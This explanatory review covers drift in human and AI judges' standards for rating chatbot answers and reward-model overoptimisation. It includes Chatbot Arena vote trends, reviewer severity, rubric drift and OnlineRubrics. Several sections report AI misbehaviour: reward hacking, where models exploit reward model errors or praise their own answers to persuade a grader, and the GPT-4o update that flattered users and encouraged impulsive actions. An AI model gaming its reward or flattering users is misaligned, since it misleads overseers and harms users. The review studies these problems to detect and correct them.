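Their model of a vote has three quantities. Two of them, qₐ and q_b, are the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, and the third, r, is the voter's threshold. The voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the threshold:

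max(qₐ, q_b) < r

A voter who doesn't choose "both are bad" prefers the better answer. If the two models stay the same, the share of "both are bad" votes can rise because voters raise their threshold for an acceptable answer, because they see the same answers as worse, or because the answers get worse, for example on harder prompts.

Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes within each pair of models, so differences between pairs could not affect the result. The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18) and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share of ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers.

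Visitors cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs that the site had used for about two months or less, so the long trend is pieced together from many short ones. As a more direct check, the researchers compared votes on the 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, or about 1.5 points a month. Among the few pairs judged over at least six months, it rose 1.1 points a month. The direction of the trend is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

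Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, among votes that chose one answer over the other, the stronger model's share had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), while rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months. The result for 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered.

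The threshold can rise without changing the ranking. Suppose that, leaving out ties, 53% of voters choose model A, 27% choose model B and 20% reject both. If the threshold rises and rejections reach 25%, the outside-option formula predicts that A's share falls to 50% and B's to 25%. A still wins about two-thirds of the votes that choose a model, so a leaderboard built on those votes would show no change.

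Across the whole site, the rising standard roughly offset the models' progress. A model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, with ties counted as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Prompts, servers, web pages and new voters

Chen and colleagues tested several explanations other than a change in voters' standards by repeating the analysis on different subsets of the votes or with extra controls:

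| Analysis | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Controls for prompt content, length and number of turns | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
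| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Harder prompts are the most serious alternative explanation for the rise. The public data omit the prompts' text but record their language, whether they involve code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. Controlling for these features hardly changed the trend, but they explain only 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so they leave a lot unmeasured. Chen and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded features were as closely tied to the date as the recorded ones, all the features together would have to explain 23% of the variation to remove the trend. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the calculation does not rule this out. A stricter test would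 compare votes on identical prompts. The nearest available data, on prompts that recurred often, showed a similar rise of 1.61 points but included too few votes to be conclusive.

A vendor can also change a fixed model's behaviour by changing its hidden instructions. Because such changes would often affect the length of the model's answers, the researchers repeated the analysis on models with stable answer lengths. They found no sign that redesigns of the voting page caused the rise either. On average, rejections jumped no more at major redesigns than at arbitrary dates.

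The last three rows show tests of whether rejections rose only because the site attracted stricter people. The researchers tracked voters by network address, which a whole household or office can share, so "same voter" is approximate. Even so, rejections rose within the same address and on the same pair of models, which a change in the pool of voters cannot explain. Newcomers who arrived later also rejected more answers on their first recorded vote, so using the site was not the only cause.

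Chen and colleagues favour a psychological explanation called adaptation, in which people judge each thing against a reference level set by the similar things they have experienced. Better AI systems raise that level. Voters were no harsher just after a comparison that included a strong model, which fits a level that builds up slowly. The evidence for adaptation is still indirect, because the average quality of the site's models rose almost in a straight line with the date, and its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over those months.

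### A higher threshold or closer scrutiny

Even if the change was entirely in the voters, they could have changed in two ways. They may have come to expect more of an answer, which raises r, or they may have looked more closely and noticed more flaws, which lowers qₐ and q_b. If closer scrutiny lowers both qualities by the same amount d, the voter rejects both answers when

max(qₐ − d, q_b − d) < r, which is the same condition as max(qₐ, q_b) < r + d

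Suppose a voter scores two answers 6 and 5 and has a threshold of 5.5, so the voter chooses the first. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both. The voter also rejects both if the threshold stays at 5.5 but the voter notices mistakes and lowers the scores to 5 and 4. The votes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them, however many there are, which change took place.

Whether raters raised their threshold or improved their scrutiny matters to a developer who wants a fixed standard. If the threshold rose, the older labels were correct by the standard of their time, and the newer ones apply a stricter one. If scrutiny improved, the standard may not have changed, and the older labels contain mistakes that the newer ones avoid. Improved scrutiny is a realistic possibility, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed many factual errors in confident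 responses.

Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with planted errors to distinguish closer scrutiny from a higher threshold for acceptance. Raters could list the errors they find and then say whether the answer is acceptable. If they find more of the planted errors than earlier raters did, scrutiny has increased. If they find the same errors but accept fewer answers, the threshold has risen.

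### Re-anchoring on frozen models

A developer can correct for drift without knowing its cause, as long as it affects all models equally. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much rejections had changed each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted these changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 unchanged models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterward, three did, and one appeared to be getting better.

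Suppose voters reject 18% of a chatbot's answers in January and 24% in June, after several updates. Over the same months, rejections of frozen models on the same site rise from 15% to 23%, so the chatbot's higher rejection rate doesn't by itself show that the updates made it worse.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, raw | 18% | 24% | +6 points |
| Frozen models | 15% | 23% | +8 points |
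| Chatbot, by January's standard | 18% | 24% − 8 = 16% | −2 points |

By January's standard, the chatbot has improved. Subtracting 8 points fails when rejections are rare, though. If voters rejected only 6% of the chatbot's answers in June, the result would be −2%. A developer can instead subtract on the log-odds scale, where the frozen models' rejection rate rose by log(0.23/0.77) − log(0.15/0.85) = 0.53. This turns 6% into 3.6% and 24% into 15.7%. In the Arena data, rejections of the weakest third of pairs and the strongest third rose by similar amounts (1.63 and 1.75 points a month), so plain subtraction is reasonable for models of ordinary quality.

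The correction removes any change that affects all the models alike, including a shift to harder prompts, so its success does not prove that voters became stricter. The frozen models still answer new prompts, and Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts with fixed answers would be a more rigorous anchor. Anchoring also restores whatever standard voters had at the starting date, so if voters in January overlooked errors, the corrected figures would not reflect those errors either.

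The same drift affects training data that include judgements of acceptability. For the 14 pairs of models, the rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% corresponds to a fall of about 0.5 in every answer's score under the outside-option formula. If a developer collected acceptability labels on chemistry prompts in 2023 and on lock-picking prompts in 2024, equally good answers on the two topics would get scores about 0.5 apart. The reward model would learn this difference as a prompt offset, although only the date of the labels caused it.

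### When the raters themselves change

Average scores can also move because the raters change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches from March to August 2026, using a checklist with nine groups of items. One reviewer scored part of every batch, and a stricter one joined in May and scored about half of each batch after that.

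Their model separates the agent from the reviewer:

score = quality of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + noise

Both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, so the difference between their averages within a batch estimates the difference in their severity. The second reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. From 9 May to 10 August, the average score rose by 0.48 standard deviations after adjusting for severity, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because the second reviewer's arrival lowered it by 0.34 (figures are rounded).

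A single correction for severity would not have been enough. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation, and the two nearly agreed about whether the video had frozen. Zhang and Esposito explain that reviewers differ most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether an event took place. The stricter reviewer was also more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings against the first reviewer's 5.0%. These estimates come mainly from two people, so the sizes of the differences may not apply elsewhere, but the pattern suggests that a written safety policy should be worded in terms of events where possible.

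The gap in severity between the two reviewers also varied across batches, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend that two raters score a fraction of every batch, and that at least one rater work on every batch. If both reviewers scored the same recordings, the analysis would also no longer depend on the assumption that neither received harder ones.

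Comparing raters with each other cannot detect drift that they share. If both reviewers had become more lenient at the same rate, the agent would appear to improve. Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with support tickets, which do not depend on the reviewers. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This is evidence that the agent did improve, although the applicants also changed over the summer and may have been more or less inclined to complain. Scoring some of the March recordings again in August would be a more direct test.

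### A proposal about raters' state

Raters who share working conditions might also drift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material changes what raters reward. They predict that strained raters will prefer responses that immediately validate a user's feelings and delay practical advice. Their paper has no data from raters. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, and acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses for reward models.

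Suppose a share f of labels comes from raters in the altered state, which raises the probability of preferring one response by δ. The average probability becomes

p = p₀ + f · δ

If f is 20% and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A Bradley–Terry model would then put the two responses 0.12 points apart instead of scoring them equally. Like any bias that raters share, this shift would remain however many raters the developer hired under the same conditions.

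Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. With these values, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters.

Testing the main prediction, that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure, would require companies' private records of what each rater saw and when. The planned pilot study would instead compare the emotional style of responses from three training stages of one open model. It could show whether the measures of style work, but not whether raters' strain caused any difference. A company could test the idea more directly by repeating a few fixed comparisons at the start and end of raters' shifts.

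### Following the standard or holding it still

Whether a developer should correct for drift depends on the purpose of the labels. People compare an assistant with the best one they know, so an answer that impressed them in 2023 may be of little use to them a year later. If the labels measure satisfaction, holding raters to the old threshold would train a reward model to accept answers that users now reject. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against removing all drift, and suggest that platforms report one measure based on a fixed standard and another based on current standards. Zhang and colleagues also argue that AI systems should adapt to changing judgements, although their evidence for a change in the average judgement is weak.

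The case for a fixed target is strongest for safety. Whether a response gives usable instructions for making a poisonous gas does not depend on how good other chatbots have become. If raters accept a warning about mixing household cleaners one year and reject it the next, under the same written policy, a reward model trained on both years' labels would learn a compromise that nobody chose. The people responsible for the policy could instead label the warning themselves and use it as an anchor that raters judge again in every later batch. A change in the raters' answers would reveal drift.

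Correcting for a shift in raters' standards could hide a problem with the policy. In Shankar and colleagues' study, one participant discovered through grading that the original instructions left out rules they cared about. If raters begin to reject responses that a safety policy allows, they may have noticed a harm that its drafters missed. A developer who records the date, rater and policy version of each label can investigate the shift, then either retrain the raters or revise the policy and relabel the affected responses.

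Chen and colleagues propose asking raters for a forced choice between two responses and, separately, whether each response is acceptable. If the choices stay as stable as they did on Chatbot Arena in 2024, a developer could combine choices collected on different dates and would need anchors only for the judgements of acceptability.

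## What happens to the learned standard when a model is trained against it

Consistent raters and good anchors help a reward model learn a standard from the responses that raters labelled. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's responses in whatever direction raises the reward model's score. Researchers would need new human labels at every stage of training to check whether the reward model still matches the raters' standard. Those labels are expensive, so most experiments use another model in place of the raters.

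### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

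The gold model is usually much larger than the models that learn from it. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

As optimisation continued, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model has moved from its starting version. Then

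gold score with best-of-N = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and a larger β makes the gain run out sooner. The researchers set the starting model's average score to 0. For best-of-N, d² = log N − (N − 1)/N, so a developer can calculate the distance d directly from N. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted results accurately up to N = 60,000.

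Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = 2, or the best of about 150 responses. The gold score there is 1. With the best of 60,000, d is 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.66. If the learned score rises by 1 for each unit of d, learned scores of 1 and 3 both correspond to a gold score of 0.75, so a threshold between them would accept the second set of responses and reject the first even though their gold scores are equal.

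The gold model never disagrees with itself or changes its standard, so rater disagreement and drift cannot explain the fall. Random error in the learned scores is not enough to explain it either. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the expected true score rises by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

for every point of learned score. With equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is truly only 1 point above average, but a higher learned score still predicts a better response. A developer could correct for such noise with a higher cut-off, as Rho and Lee did for best-of-N sampling. Since the gold score actually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors either break these assumptions or have another source. One plausible source is a feature that raises the learned score well beyond its value to the gold model.

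Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but it didn't exploit the reward model's errors any more. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the learned score at a given distance without raising the gold score. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

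The design cannot show where human approval would peak. The gold and learned models also had the same architecture, so they may share errors that people don't make.

### Split votes and two anchors

Human raters, unlike the gold model, often disagree. If three of five prefer the first response in a pair, a majority label records a win for that response, while a soft label records 60%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the soft label learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two responses. If it is trained on the majority label instead, it can always reduce its loss by widening the gap.

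Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared these two methods with a model that gives each response a mean score r and a spread s, which represents how much raters differ about it. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the probability that raters prefer response 1 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

As in the Bradley–Terry model, preference pairs cannot determine the level of the scores. They cannot determine the scale either, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two anchors, which are fixed thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and label each response as above or below each one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response lies above the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

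s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of raters place a response above the lower threshold and 50% above the upper one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is 2 and r is 1. For another response, with figures of 98% and 50%, s is about 1 and r is again about 1. On average, raters score the two responses equally, but they disagree less about the second.

In the experiments, however, an existing reward model or an AI judge scored every response instead of human raters, and the researchers set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. A response therefore counted as good if it scored higher than most of the dataset, so it could lose that label in a stronger dataset. Thresholds set this way fix a scale but don't tie it to a written policy.

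Fang and colleagues then used each reward model in best-of-N sampling and in reinforcement learning, with a separate public reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the gold standard. In best-of-N, the Bradley–Terry models trained on soft labels and on majority votes performed about as well as the mean-and-spread model without anchors. In reinforcement learning, the majority-vote model and the unanchored mean-and-spread model quickly degraded. The anchored versions did best in best-of-N and remained stable in reinforcement learning.

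A developer who tested only best-of-N sampling would have missed the difference. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and chooses among responses the starting model already writes. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, and majority labels exaggerate those gaps on the pairs where raters were most divided. That may explain the majority-vote model's decline, but not that of the unanchored mean-and-spread model.

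The spread is also useful for selecting responses. A developer can replace the mean with a pessimistic score, r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s, where q is small, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues used the low end of each response's range. At q = 0.1, the two example responses score −1.56 and −0.28, so the one that raters agree about scores higher. Lower values of q gave higher gold scores in the best-of-N test.

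Two features of the study make the decline harder to interpret. First, the reward models learned from MultiPref, a dataset with several raters per pair, while the gold model learned from UltraFeedback. A falling gold score could therefore partly reflect a difference between two standards, unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, where the gold model supplied the training labels. Second, the anchored models received information from a strong scorer that the others did not get. With MultiPref as training data, one anchored version was 80.4% accurate on RewardBench, against 71.7% for the soft-label Bradley–Terry model, but it was slightly behind on a second benchmark, PPE-P, at 58.2% against 59.3%.

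### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well reward models transfer between datasets, without any reinforcement learning. For each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, they trained a small reward model on the original labels and used it to label more pairs for a larger model. They tested both models on new pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

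In one test, a larger model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its small teacher on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on the RAIL dataset. A model trained with a different method was more accurate than the teacher on PKU-SafeRLHF but 0.39 points less accurate on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Le and colleagues suspected that training had replaced general features inside the larger model with features specific to one dataset, so they added a penalty for changing its internal representations. In one helpfulness test, the penalty raised the larger model's lead over the teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The penalty did not always work. A model trained with it on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.33 points on that dataset but trailed it by 2.61 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

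The datasets differ in their raters and instructions as well as their prompts, so a wrong prediction on a new dataset may only mean that its raters applied a different standard. Reinforcement learning is probably a harder test, because it moves the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, while the new datasets contain ordinary responses.

### Rubric scores that fall and rise

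Optimisation can affect rubrics too, even though they state their criteria openly. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for virtual try-on, which shows a person in a photograph wearing a different garment. The judge, GPT-5-mini, wrote a rubric for each pair of photograph and garment and marked every item as passed or failed.

| Stage of training | Rubric items failed |
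|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40 | 3% |
| Around step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues interpret the rebound as a change in the judge, which they claim gave different verdicts on images of similar quality at different points in training. If so, the standard changed even though the judge was the same model throughout.

The images may have changed instead. The researchers also had GPT-5, a different model, count the errors in each image, weighting major ones more heavily. The rubric-trained model's weighted error count averaged 5.06 at step 40. At step 60 it averaged 5.60 on one test set and 5.53 on the other. Ikezogwo and colleagues describe this decline as overfitting to the reward, and noticed that the rubric-trained model had begun to blur garment details. A judge with a fixed standard would therefore also have failed more items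 after step 40.

Worse images do not fully explain the higher failure rate, though. Before training, GPT-5 counted 6.02 errors per image on the first test set and 5.49 on the second. By that measure, the images at step 60 were better than the originals on one set and about as good on the other, yet GPT-5-mini marked more rubric items as failed than it had at the start. GPT-5-mini may have become stricter. The change could also come from the rubrics, since GPT-5-mini wrote a separate one for each pair and the two failure rates are therefore based on different questions. Each batch also had only three pairs, so a few difficult garments could move the average. The researchers could test their claim by having the judge mark saved images from steps 40 and 60 again, in random order and with the same rubrics.

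The judge was unreliable on single images. In a version of the experiment where GPT-5-mini listed each error, it found none in an image missing a dress's long sleeves and 17 in another image of the same dress. Random judging errors like these would add scatter to the failure rate but would not by themselves make it fall and then rise.

In one example rubric, 19 of the 37 items were generic checks, such as whether the image contained duplicated limbs, and every image passed them. Items that all outputs pass raise every score equally, so they do not help separate good outputs from bad ones during training.

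### Adding criteria during training

A criterion can also become useless during training, once the language model learns to satisfy it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a chemistry question whose rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. They also cite earlier work in which language models learned to praise their own answers as relevant, which often persuaded the AI grader.

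OnlineRubrics extends the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current language model with eight from an earlier version, either the starting one or the one from the previous step. Another language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to those that people wrote. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total positive weight.

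Rezaei and colleagues justify the extra criteria with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, then

error in the training direction ≤ G · Σ |wᵢ|

where the sum covers the omitted criteria and G measures how sensitive the language model's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding an omitted criterion shrinks the sum. The result assumes that the grader applies every criterion correctly and that the existing weights are right, so it does not guarantee that a criterion written by another language model belongs in the standard.

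The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and tested it on fixed rubrics written by people. The last column of the table is for the version that used the previous step for comparison.

| Measure | Before training | Fixed human-written rubrics | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on general rubrics | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Score on expert rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
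| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

The two rubric scores are the best evidence for the method, because the added criteria could have improved results only on those criteria but also raised scores on a standard that did not change. The gains are small, at a little over 2 points each. The gain on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, is larger at 8.6 points but falls to 2.4 after the adjustment for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers.

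OnlineRubrics deliberately changes the standard to keep the rubric from becoming obsolete. In the limewater example, both answers score 9/9 at first. If a later step adds a criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant facts, the second answer's score falls to 9/12, or 0.75, although the answer is the same. This does no harm when training compares responses under one version of the rubric, but the answer would pass a fixed threshold of 0.8 at one step and fail it at the next. A developer who wants to compare scores over time needs a separate, fixed rubric, which Rezaei and colleagues used for their tests.

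The choice of comparison model also determines which problems the method can find. If a language model develops a bad habit slowly, its responses will closely resemble those from the previous step, and comparing the two may never reveal the habit. Comparing with the starting version should reveal slow changes more easily. The two choices performed similarly in the experiments, but the experiments did not test for gradual habits.

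### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT provides evidence from real users, though without experimental controls. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users instead of giving its most honest answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

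OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a day later. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company starts from the principles in its Model Spec, then uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply them. This written standard did not prevent the sycophancy. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to write instructions that steer the model away from sycophancy.

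In the second post, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the results from its other tests and from trial users were favourable.

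A simple example shows how an added signal could have this effect. Suppose the total reward is the main reward model's score plus w times a user-approval score. A candid answer scores 1 on the main model and 0 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0 and 1. When w is 0.5, the candid answer gets the higher total, 1 to 0.5. When w is 1.5, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1. Neither scorer's standard has changed, and each might predict its own labels perfectly, so monitoring them separately would not have revealed the problem.

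The GPT-4o case may therefore differ from the gold-model experiments, in which the language model exploited errors in a reward model trained to match a standard. A thumbs-up may accurately record what a user liked at that moment, in which case the mistake would be giving that approval so much weight. Reward-model errors and too much weight on approval can also occur together, and the public accounts do not separate them.

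Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had criticised the first post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. Such an account is strong evidence for what the company did and when, especially as it admits mistakes. It is weaker evidence for the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI was explaining its own failure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the behaviour from outside the company, but outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the added signal and change nothing else.

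Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by Willison, measures sycophancy without tracing it to a reward signal. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge whether its model was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall average alone would hide most of the problem in those two topics. A developer could run the same classifier on fixed prompts before and after each update, which would test for sycophancy without relying on the approval of the users being flattered.
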